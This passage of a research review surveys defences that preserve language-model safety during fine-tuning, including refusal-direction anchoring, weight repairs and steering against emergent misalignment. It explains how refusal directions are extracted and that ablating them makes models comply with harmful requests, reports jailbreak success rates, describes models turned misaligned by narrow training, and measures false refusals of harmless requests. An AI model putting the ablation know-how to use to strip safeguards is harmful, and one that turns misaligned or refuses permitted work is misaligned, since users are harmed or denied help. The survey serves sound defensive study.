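They also compared the main directions of different updates. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most, except in models trained specifically on safe answers, where the maths and safety updates overlapped most. The results were similar for models whose safety training used preferences instead of example answers. If safety had its own subspace, the safety and harmful updates should have overlapped more with each other than with the maths updates, because both would act on that subspace, in opposite ways.

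This is strong evidence against using the dominant directions of alignment as a safety filter. It is hard to reconcile with the good results for Safe LoRA and AsFT. It also makes the missing control for AsFT more important, because if the direction isn't special, the benefit may come from smaller updates. But the experiments don't establish Ponkshe and colleagues' broader claim that safety is not linearly separable at all, in the weights or in the hidden states.

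For the hidden states, they compared the main directions of variation for maths prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for the maths prompts. However, two groups can share their main directions and still be perfectly separable. For example, harmful prompts could be spread widely along a line at height 1, and harmless prompts just as widely along a parallel line at height −1. Both groups would have the same main direction of variation, but height alone would separate them. Cao and colleagues found such a separation in 138 fine-tuned models, although some of it came from differences between the collections of prompts.

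Wei and colleagues also found that the parts of the weights most important for safety are important for everything. They found components whose removal broke safety without reducing accuracy only after subtracting what ordinary answers need. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the dominant directions without that subtraction. Llama-2 may therefore have a small part specific to safety alongside a much larger shared part, which would be consistent with both results. But in the freezing experiment, freezing the weights found by Wei and colleagues' method didn't preserve safety.

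GuardSpace is the hardest case for Ponkshe and colleagues to explain. They predict that a projection will not suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness, yet GuardSpace cut the HS on maths from 56.0% to 3.6% while accuracy rose from 23.8% to 28.0%. Its projection comes from the inputs that harmful prompts produce, a different kind of subspace from any they tested in the weights. The method requires only that harmful prompts look different from the task, and maths problems, film reviews and news stories look very different from requests for help with crime. A fairer test would be a task whose prompts resemble harmful ones, such as questions about medicines or computer security. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, GuardSpace should then either stop protecting the model or stop it from learning the task.

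### What would re-estimating the directions solve?

A natural response to both objections is to recalculate the protected directions during training. This would address the part of Springer and colleagues' argument that still applies when the projection is constant. If x becomes important for safety halfway through training, only a new estimate can reflect that. SAP already makes a new estimate at every step.

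Re-estimation would not help with entanglement. If learning the task and staying safe depend on the same directions, a new estimate will still include them, and the trade-off between safety and usefulness will remain. Re-estimation also would not make a small sample of harmful requests more representative, or prevent training from weakening safety through changes outside the protected part.

Re-estimating F can also introduce a new problem, because F measures sensitivity around the model's current behaviour. If the model has already begun to comply with some harmful requests, an estimate taken from its current answers protects that behaviour too, and small losses between estimates can add up. A method that re-estimates F therefore needs a fixed reference, such as the original model or a set of safe answers. SAP's 50 contrastive pairs serve this purpose, since they don't change as the model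 does. GuardSpace avoids the problem by never re-estimating, but it then depends entirely on how well a few hundred prompts represent all the harmful requests the model will later receive.

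## Can safety be kept by holding hidden states in place?

Freezing a weight doesn't keep a model safe if training changes the hidden states that the weight acts on. Several methods therefore constrain the hidden states instead, while letting the model adapt. Most of them rely on the refusal direction, so they need evidence that this direction controls refusal and that fine-tuning damages it.

### How researchers find the refusal direction

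Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It takes the difference r between the average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, at every layer and at every token position between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. Each r is a candidate for the refusal direction. A model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidates. Some may only reflect a difference in topic or wording between the two sets of requests, so the next step is to intervene on the model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describe two tests that a candidate should pass:

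1. Adding it to the hidden state, h′ = h + r, makes the model refuse harmless requests.
2. Removing it, h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh), makes the model answer harmful ones. Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then r̂ᵀh, the projection of h onto r̂, is 2. Removing this direction from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto r̂ is zero.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, give the full selection rule. They average over 128 requests of each kind and test the candidate directions on 32 more. They pick the direction whose removal leaves the fewest refusals of harmful requests, provided that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changes the model's predictions on those harmless requests. They exclude the last fifth of the layers, where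 a direction might simply encode words such as "sorry".

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports that permanently removing the direction by editing the weights gave attack success rates (ASR) of up to about 80% on Qwen chat models. This is good evidence that the original models need the direction to refuse, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning weakens refusal by disturbing the same direction.

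### How fine-tuning moves it

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, re-extracted the refusal direction at intervals during fine-tuning and measured its cosine similarity with the original. They trained chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 for ten epochs (passes over the data) on reasoning problems mixed with Alpaca instruction data. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start of training causes large updates, which make the direction drift more.

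In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) kept the original directions fixed and measured how strongly harmful requests still activated them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between the hidden state and its projection onto those directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. The cosine fell more in the first tenth of training than in the last three tenths.

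Chhabra and colleagues found that in a medical version of Llama 2, layer 13 added about a quarter less along the refusal direction on harmful requests than it did in the original model. The layer was receiving weaker inputs from earlier layers, and changes to its own weights caused almost none of the drop, so freezing it would hardly have helped.

However, drift at a single layer does not reliably show how much safety a model has lost. Han and Takahashi compared public fine-tuned models with the originals at one middle layer. In Sushi-Coder, a programming version of Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal direction had barely moved, yet the model's safety score was 13.5 points lower. Across all the models, drift was only weakly related to an overall score that combined safety with usefulness. Measuring only a middle layer may miss drift closer to the output, where Du and colleagues found a lot of it.

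The total distance that hidden states move is also a poor guide to safety. *Safety Anchor* describes a stress test in which a model was trained on harmful examples under a strict limit on that distance. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance stayed nearly constant, but the share of answers flagged as harmful rose from 12% to 59%. Benign training moved the hidden states further than this harmful training did. A defence therefore has to choose which changes to prevent, and on which inputs.

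### ProCon: holding the projection

ProCon, Du and colleagues' method, penalises changes in each hidden state's projection on the original refusal direction:

L = L_task + α Σ |r̂ᵀx_now − r̂ᵀx_original|

The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers. In the two-number example, moving the hidden state from (2, 1) to (1.2, 1.6) adds nothing to the loss, because the projection is still 2. Moving it equally far, to (1.4, 0.2), halves the projection and adds α to the loss. At each layer, the model can change the hidden state freely in every direction but one.

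A constant α of 0.1 or 0.2 gave some protection without hurting task performance. Raising it to 1 or 2 gave more protection, but the model learned the task less well. Because most drift happens early, Du and colleagues tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs and none after that. They also added 1,000 safety examples to the training data. The table gives the average ASR over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A keyword rule counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

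| Method | Llama 2, benign data | Llama 3, benign data | Qwen 2, benign data | Llama 2, 100 harmful examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% | 6.1% |
| SFT | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| SFT with safety examples | 35.3% | not reported | not reported | 46.4% |
| ProCon, constant penalty | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| ProCon, early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% | 39.8% |
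| ProCon, early penalty with safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| SWAT with safety examples | 24.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 32.0% |

The full version of ProCon has the lowest ASR after fine-tuning in every column, and its task accuracy is within a point of SFT's. On Llama 2, the penalty and the safety examples both clearly contribute. The penalty's contribution is much less clear on Llama 3, because adding safety examples cut the ASR from 37.9% to 9.2% and Du and colleagues don't report how well the examples work alone. SWAT, an earlier method from the same group that shifts early learning to parts of the model less important for safety, does almost as well on Llama 3 with the same examples. ProCon's lead over SWAT is large on Llama 2 but only about one standard error on the other two models.

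The penalty's benefit also depends on the type of prompt, which the average doesn't show. On plain requests from AdvBench, Llama 2 trained with safety examples alone had an average harmfulness score of 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.04 for full ProCon. On one set of role-play jailbreaks, it scored 4.46 with safety examples alone and 1.15 with full ProCon. Safety examples alone may be enough for a developer worried mainly about direct requests.

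The harmful data in the last column make up less than 1% of the training set, but the constant penalty alone did little to counter them. One likely reason is that ProCon holds hidden states in place only on the training answers, which are mostly harmless. The refusal direction is the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, so the harmful average can still move when the harmless one is fixed. Adding safety examples applies the penalty to harmful requests too, as Du and colleagues intend, but it also trains the model to refuse.

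ProCon reduced drift, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell with it. That fits the idea that drift causes the damage, but penalising a randomly chosen direction might also slow harmful learning, and Du and colleagues report no such control. It's also unclear why a penalty that ends early should protect a model through ten more epochs of ordinary training. They say the model learns little of the task in the early phase, so most of that learning happens after the penalty stops. Perhaps the largest changes come from learning the general style of the answers, which the model has already done by the time the penalty ends.

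### Is one direction enough?

Protecting one direction, like freezing one set of weights, may not be enough if refusal also depends on others. RefusalGuard therefore protects a cone, meaning all combinations of several refusal directions with non-negative coefficients.

RefusalGuard doesn't change the model's weights at all. It uses representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which learns small edits to the hidden states and keeps them in place after training. An edit has the form

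Δh = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R and W are small trained matrices and b is a trained vector. RefusalGuard adds the penalty λ‖PΔh‖², where P projects onto the space spanned by the refusal directions. The penalty therefore covers the whole space, and the cone's non-negative weights play no part in it.

Every edit is a combination of the rows of R. If training makes those rows orthogonal to the refusal directions, the edits add nothing along those directions for any input, including harmful requests that never appeared in training. ProCon's penalty doesn't guarantee this. But RefusalGuard's penalty covers only each layer's own edit. An edit in layer 8 can be harmless there and still change what layer 16 computes along that layer's refusal directions, without being penalized. ProCon would detect this change on its training answers, because it compares every layer with the original model.

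Asif and Amiri tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three benign datasets and, separately, on ten harmful examples. ASR is measured on AdvBench. Accuracy is measured on the task in the first column, except in the last row, where it is measured on maths.

| Training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
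| Medical exam questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Ten harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% | 76.0% | 67.0% |

Part of the difference could come from using ReFT instead of LoRA, but a further experiment isolates the penalty's effect. With λ at zero, ReFT alone gave an ASR of 41%. Raising λ to 0.1 cut this to 12% and lowered the usefulness score only from 0.781 to 0.772.

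The ASR figures for RefusalGuard are hard to believe, though. After training on the ten harmful examples, the model supposedly complied with 0.9% of the AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its answers received the top harmfulness rating or close to it, which a refusal should not. On the DirectHarm4 benchmark, the figures were 2% and 33%. The average harmfulness on AdvBench was 1.85, almost exactly what it would be if 21% of the answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1. If the harmfulness ratings are right, RefusalGuard still improves greatly on LoRA, for which 67% of answers had a top rating, but it doesn't keep the model nearly as safe as the ASR suggests.

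The results also don't show how many directions a defence should protect. Asif and Amiri say they vary the size of the cone, but they report no results for this and no comparison with a single direction.

Both methods find their directions once, before training, and keep them fixed. Re-estimating the directions during training may be difficult. Xie and colleagues tried it for a different purpose, training a model to refuse even when the refusal direction has been removed. They returned to a fixed direction because the re-estimated ones were unstable and often failed the two causal tests.

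### Anchoring the answers to harmful requests

Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), the method proposed in *Safety Anchor*, doesn't need a refusal direction. It takes a few harmful requests, called anchors, and records the last layer's hidden state at the end of each one in the original model. During fine-tuning it adds the penalty

λ × average of ‖h_now − h_original‖²

over the anchors, with λ set to 50. A language model scores each possible next token t by the inner product hᵀw_t, where w_t is a fixed vector for that token. If h stays the same on an anchor, so do all the scores, and the model is as likely to begin with a refusal as it was before. Changes in earlier layers can't get around this. The assurance covers only the first token of the answer, and only for the anchors themselves.

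With eight anchors, the protection extended to a thousand other requests. The experiment fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B for 20 epochs on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples. The harmful score (HS) averaged 5.7% with SBR and 70.7% with SFT, and task performance was nearly the same. The token-by-token weighting that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025 came second, with an HS of 25.1%. Even one anchor kept the HS below 10%.

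It is surprising that anchoring on eight harmful requests can preserve refusals on a thousand, and this suggests that harmful requests share much of the mechanism that leads to a refusal. It does not show that the mechanism is a single direction, because SBR holds the entire final hidden state in place. The anchors and the test requests also both come from BeaverTails, so requests of a very different kind would be a harder test. Guo and colleagues repaired models with ten safety examples, so SBR should also be compared with simply mixing eight refusals into the training data and repeating them as often as SBR uses its anchors. That comparison would show how much the anchoring adds.

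ProCon worked much less well when Du and colleagues applied its penalty only to the last layer. On Llama 2, the ASR was 48.3%, compared with 28.8% when the penalty covered all layers. SBR also uses only the last layer, yet it does well against a far larger share of harmful data. The models and tests differ, but the most likely explanation is that SBR holds hidden states in place on harmful requests, where refusal happens, while ProCon does so on whatever the training set contains.

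*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* constrains both the model's predictions and its hidden states. The first constraint searches for a perturbation that drives the predictions as far as possible from those of a frozen safe copy, then trains the model to stay close to the copy even under that perturbation. The second, RepAnchor, penalises changes in the hidden states of the layers that drift most. These were layers 28 to 32 after training on code or finance and layers 18 to 22 after training on medicine. Most of the drift came within the first 50 to 250 steps.

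After benign fine-tuning with both parts, the ASR was 2.5% for code, 2.0% for finance and 4.0% for medicine, all slightly below the original model's rate. The model also solved 78% of programming problems, compared with 72% after SFT. These are some of the best results for benign data, but the abstract gives no figures for either part alone or for harmful fine-tuning.

The abstract argues that safety collapses at the output, not in the hidden states, because the average similarity between the original and fine-tuned hidden states stayed above 0.988. The similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is not well suited to this question because it ignores rotations and a shift along one direction among thousands can hardly affect it. A similarity of 0.988 is therefore compatible with all the drift in the refusal direction that Du and colleagues measured.

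### Repairing a model after training

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can't change how its maker trained it, but can still edit its weights. Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) strengthens the refusal direction with the update

W′ = W + λ v(vᵀW)

where v is a direction of length 1 taken from the original model. With λ at 0.2, each edited matrix writes 20% more along v than before. With λ at −1 it writes nothing along v, which is the attack that Arditi and colleagues described. Han and Takahashi warn that anyone who publishes such a direction also helps attackers.

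SPECTRA, the method of Chhabra and colleagues, makes nearly the same edit but restricts it to the outputs that harmful requests produce most strongly:

W′ = W + α r(rᵀΠW)

Here Π is the projection onto those outputs, so the edit should act mainly on harmful requests. For the Llama models, however, Π keeps at least half of the 4,096 dimensions, so the filter is not narrow.

A repair could use the refusal direction from either the original or the fine-tuned model, and inject it at the layer where either model's direction was found. Chhabra and colleagues compared these options on their medical Llama 2, using the edit without Π. They tested the repaired models with GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and with an attack that changes how the model samples its answers.

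| Direction injected | Layer | ASR, GCG | ASR, altered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 31% | 18.4% |
| Original model's | 13, from the fine-tuned model | 4% | 10.8% |
| Original model's | 14, from the original model | 20% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 13 | 25% | 16.4% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 14 | 27% | 18.6% |
| Difference between the two | 13 | 4% | 13.6% |

The original model's direction worked best, at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction was found. Chhabra and colleagues say this is because it responds more selectively to harmful requests at the last token before the answer. But they extracted it at that token, and the fine-tuned model's direction four tokens earlier. The comparison therefore changes both the source model and the token position, and the position may matter more. All the results come from one model, and those for GCG also look fragile.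 They jump from 4% to 20% between neighbouring layers, and the difference between the two directions did as well as the best one.

SPECTRA cut the ASR under GCG from 66% to 1% for Gemma 2 trained on finance and from 36% to 0% for Gemma 2 trained on medicine. It helped less with Llama 2 trained on law (66% to 43%) and finance (62% to 47%). All three Llama versions already refused every plain AdvBench request, so their results mostly measure added resistance to jailbreaks.

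Both edits amplify an existing signal. If fine-tuning has reduced the projection on the refusal direction to zero, multiplying it by 1.2 changes nothing. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals usually keep some separation between harmful and harmless requests, which would explain why amplification can work after benign fine-tuning. Thorough harmful fine-tuning might leave less to amplify, but there is little evidence on this. SDA was tested on one model trained on harmful data, a version of Qwen3-1.7B. The harmful training had lowered the model's safety score by only 2.7 points, and SDA raised it by 4.6 points.

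### Do these methods cause refusals of harmless requests?

Amplifying the refusal direction can easily make a model too cautious. Suppose a model refuses whenever its hidden state's projection onto that direction exceeds 3.5, and fine-tuning has lowered the projection to 3.2 for harmful requests. Multiplying by 1.2 raises it to 3.84 and restores the refusals. But a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, might have a projection of 3.0. The same multiplication raises that to 3.6, so the model refuses the harmless question too.

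Han and Takahashi measured both effects, using three sets of harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals. The table shows their scores converted to rates and averaged over the fine-tuned models in each family.

| Original model | ASR: original | ASR: fine-tuned | ASR: with SDA | False refusals: original | False refusals: fine-tuned | False refusals: with SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.1% | 40.7% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
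| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 53.6% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4% | 34.0% | 32.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.0% | 47.3% | 41.7% | 55.4% | 58.9% | 66.5% |

SDA made every model family safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For the two larger models, false refusals rose by more than the attack success rate fell. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because all three judge models agreed on only 22% of answers, and using a single judge could turn some of the safety gains into losses.

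The choice of harmless requests used to compute the direction also matters. Han and Takahashi's default set included some that sounded dangerous. When they replaced the whole set with ordinary Alpaca instructions, SDA reduced false refusals in two models where it had previously increased them. This is surprising, because dangerous-sounding examples should help to separate harm from wording. They chose those two models because the default had done badly on them, so the improvement may not carry over to others.

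On 1,000 Alpaca instructions, SPECTRA changed the false refusal rate by between −0.8 and 1.3 points, while adding a refusal direction to the hidden states in the ordinary way raised it by about 94 points. This shows that SPECTRA doesn't disrupt everyday use, but few of those instructions were likely to trigger a refusal, and SDA's side effects appeared on requests that were.

ProCon, RefusalGuard and SBR try to keep the original model's behaviour, so in principle they should add fewer false refusals than a method that amplifies it. Du and colleagues and Asif and Amiri measured only task performance, which can't confirm this. Holding hidden states in place also preserves any excessive caution the original model had. The original Llama-3.2-1B, for example, refused 73% of Han and Takahashi's harmless requests. If a company fine-tuned such a model to answer more of them, the defence would work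 against that training.

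## Does adding or removing a trait's direction during training stop the weights from learning it?

A fine-tuned model can keep refusing dangerous requests and still flatter its users, make things up or give reckless advice. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.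 The model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant that would write such answers, and then to act like that assistant on other subjects too.

Training on bad medical, legal or financial advice can have the same effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that even training on unpopular tastes in art can cause it. Most of these cases are harmful fine-tuning, although the person who chose the data may not know that the advice is bad.

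*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's direction to the model's hidden states during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT; Casademunt et al., 2025) instead removes unwanted directions during training. Neither intervention is applied at deployment.

### Choosing the direction

Preventative steering begins with a person who names a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and describes it in plain language. The model answers a set of questions under a system prompt that asks for the trait, and again under one that asks for the opposite. A judge model discards answers that don't show the behaviour they should. The trait vector at a given layer is then

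e = average h (with the trait) − average h (without it)

where h is the hidden state, averaged over the tokens of each answer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers for each trait. The calculation is the same as for the refusal direction, but the contrast is between two characters instead of two kinds of request.

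Answers that differ in character also differ in wording, so the vector may pick up both. Nadaf avoids this by having the model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf then takes the four main directions of the resulting differences, much as in principal component analysis. The directions from four unrelated domains, including code and sports, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones. Since Nadaf extracted them before any harmful training, the structure must already have been in the model.

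A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest directions that nobody has thought to name. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ Σ zₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k and zₖ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. One SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually have a language model label each feature from the texts that activate it.

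In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the user still has to decide which features are unwanted. The paper's tool compares the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset and predicts which features training will strengthen or weaken. Across all of Dolci, a widely used public dataset, its predictions explained 90% of the variation in how features changed. The tool also found that Dolci contains examples that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and models trained on it did refuse fewer harmful requests. Finding such problems from the data is an advantage over naming traits in advance, because few people would have guessed that a standard dataset would weaken refusals.

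### Why adding a trait can keep it out of the weights

Let t be the amount of a trait in the hidden state. Suppose that the model starts with t at 0 and that the training answers fit best when t is 3. Steering adds α to t, so the loss is ½(t + α − 3)² and its gradient is

∂L/∂t = t + α − 3

Without steering, training raises t to 3. With α at 2, training raises t only to 1, where it stays after the vector is removed. With α at 3, t stays at 0, and with α at 4, training lowers it to −1. Two common descriptions of the method can therefore both be right, depending on the strength of the steering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that steering means the model no longer needs to move towards the trait, while Kaczér and colleagues explain that it forces the weights away from the trait.

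CAFT uses projection, which sets t to zero before it reaches later layers. The loss then no longer depends on t, so its gradient with respect to t is zero and training doesn't push the weights to change t. But the error of 3 remains, and training may reduce it through another direction. Steering at the right strength leaves no error, but it adds the same vector to every token, including those where the trait wouldn't help.

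The same formula predicts that steering away from a trait during training makes the weights learn it more strongly. With α at −2, training compensates by raising t to 5, which is worse than no steering. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that fits this prediction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the misaligned direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. Each result comes from a single run, but the experiment is good evidence for the argument because most people would have expected the opposite.

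Bhalla and colleagues frame the argument in terms of probability and call it "explaining away". If the data would make answers with the trait eight times as likely, and the vector alone makes them four times as likely, the weights only have to supply the remaining factor of two. A prompt can serve the same purpose as a vector. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out at deployment. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this one sentence substantially reduced emergent misalignment from several datasets. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, point out that inoculation prompting is simpler than steering because it changes only the prompts.

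Like preventative steering, SAP would add the trait in the example. A small harmful step that raises t by ε changes the task loss by about ε(t + α − 3). SAP is designed to increase this change, L_su, which grows with α. It would choose the direction from gradients at every step and for every token. It needs no named trait, only pairs of safe and harmful answers. Those pairs all concern harmful requests, so there is no particular reason to expect SAP to prevent sycophancy or invented facts. SAP's perturbation is also tiny. Its default settings would give an α of about 0.000001 in this example, while removing the pressure takes an α of 3. The gradients in a language model have different sizes, so the figure doesn't carry over, but SAP clearly isn't designed to supply the whole trait as preventative steering does.

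### How well preventative steering works

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Adding an "evil" vector during SFT prevented emergent misalignment very well and left the answers coherent. But it also made the models worse at the narrow bad task, and under reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning its task at all. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, and one steered towards evil may write few that earn a reward. In SFT, the answers come from the dataset, so steering doesn't change them. Of the methods Kaczér and colleagues tried, mixing in carefully chosen ordinary examples worked best overall.

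In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method also affects refusals. They trained three models on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, this training raised the judged level of the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait level at full steering strength, and the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

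| Trait | Model | Trait level, steered | ASR, no steering | ASR, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

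Steering did poorly at preventing the trait in five of the six cases. It did little harm to the model, since MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths and coherence didn't fall. Stronger steering might therefore have worked better, as the formula suggests.

The hallucination vector improved refusals far more than it reduced hallucination. Most of the drop in ASR came at strengths up to 1.25, when the models still hallucinated almost as much as before. Perhaps the vector mainly captures a willingness to answer anything, including questions that the model should decline or admit it can't answer. If so, adding the vector during training would reduce the pressure on the weights to learn that willingness. Tang and colleagues did not try a random vector, though, so some of the benefit could come from disturbing the hidden states in any direction. The improvement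 also depends on the test. The two steered Qwen models still complied with about 25% to 43% of unsafe requests from XSTest. The small changes with sycophancy could easily be chance, because each figure comes from one run.

These datasets all teach a bad trait openly, which makes it easy to find and counter. When Bhalla and colleagues openly taught traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, by rewriting 5% of the training data, steering and inoculation prompting both reduced the traits substantially. They then tried a more realistic task, restoring the refusals that Dolci weakens, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit there, so they dropped it.

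Steering was also weaker here than subtracting a concept's score from the reward. The first version steered against refusal on the preferred answers, so that the weights would have to learn more of it. After training, the refusal vector had less influence on the model's behaviour, which suggests that the model had learned to work around the steering. Adding the refusal vector on the rejected answers worked better, because it reduced the training pressure to unlearn refusal.

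Traits that occur together are hard to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to overuse bold text, its use of emoji and tables often changed too. SAE features were more selective than other directions, but they removed less of the target habit. Steering against sycophancy might similarly make a model somewhat less polite.

### Removing directions during training

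Nadaf tested CAFT-style projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on bad advice without projection, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Projecting the four-direction persona subspace out of its hidden states throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. The difference is large, although the random subspace is an imperfect control because it probably contained much less of what the model normally uses.

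The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, with the share of such answers falling from about 90% to zero. Nadaf counts this as a serious drawback because it shows that the method doesn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. For a company that had used bad medical data by mistake, it would be a benefit. Researchers ask models to keep the narrow bad behaviour because this is a demanding test of precision, but few developers would want the behaviour itself. They would care more about whether projection stops a model from learning useful things. Nadaf's model did follow a harmless dataset fully under the same projection, but Nadaf measured this with the judge's alignment rating, on which any well-behaved model would score highly.

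A further result complicates the gradient argument. Intervening on the hidden states worked, but when Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight gradient, so that the trained matrices could not learn to write along them directly, misalignment stayed at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. One possible explanation is that earlier layers can still change the input to a restricted matrix, which is also why weight freezing failed. Another is that Nadaf restricted the wrong directions, since the weight changes in misaligned models were concentrated in others. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, which could also explain the different results.

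The timing of the removal also matters. Nadaf trained a model normally and projected the subspace out only while the model wrote its answers, which reduced misalignment by about 36%. The rest apparently remained because the model had already learned other ways to express it.

### Blocking the features that cause misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a gentler restriction and choose its targets by experiment. They first let a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct become misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They then find the features to block in three steps:

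1. Compare the SAE features of the two models on 44 test prompts, and keep the 500 features that changed most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and push the misaligned model the other way to see whether that repairs it.
3. Adjust the strength for each promising feature so that the answers stay coherent, and keep the 20 with the largest effects.

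A judge model's ratings thus decide which features are unwanted. Training then starts again from the original model, with a penalty on any blocked feature that grows:

L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, zₖ,now − zₖ,original)²

For features that fall as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to decreases instead. This penalty is zero whenever a feature moves in the safe direction, whereas ProCon penalises movement both ways along the refusal direction.

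After one pass over the financial data with plain SFT, 40% of the model's answers on other subjects were misaligned. The figure fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the SAE removed most of that incoherence. The features found with financial advice also worked for six other kinds of bad data, including bad legal advice and insecure code, so a developer doesn't need to create a misaligned model for every new dataset. On average over these six, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the narrow behaviour fell by 4%.

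BLOCK-EM has better controls than most methods of this kind. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and blocking the 20 features that changed most, without testing whether they caused it, reduced it only partly. For the same reduction in misalignment, BLOCK-EM also kept more of the narrow behaviour than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did. But BLOCK-EM's inventors ran that comparison, and the final test has only 29 prompts.

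### How the trait can return

BLOCK-EM's protection wears off with longer training. After two passes over the financial data with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, even though the blocked features had stayed blocked. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the newly misaligned model and found 20 other features in the same layer, with about 60% as much influence on misalignment as the original 20. Blocking a larger set of 100 features that included both groups kept misalignment lower but did not stop it from returning. The gradient argument allows for this other route, because training still pushes the model to fit the bad answers and the penalty blocks only some of the ways to produce them. Searching for new features during training might help, but it would mean repeating a search that takes a lot of compute.

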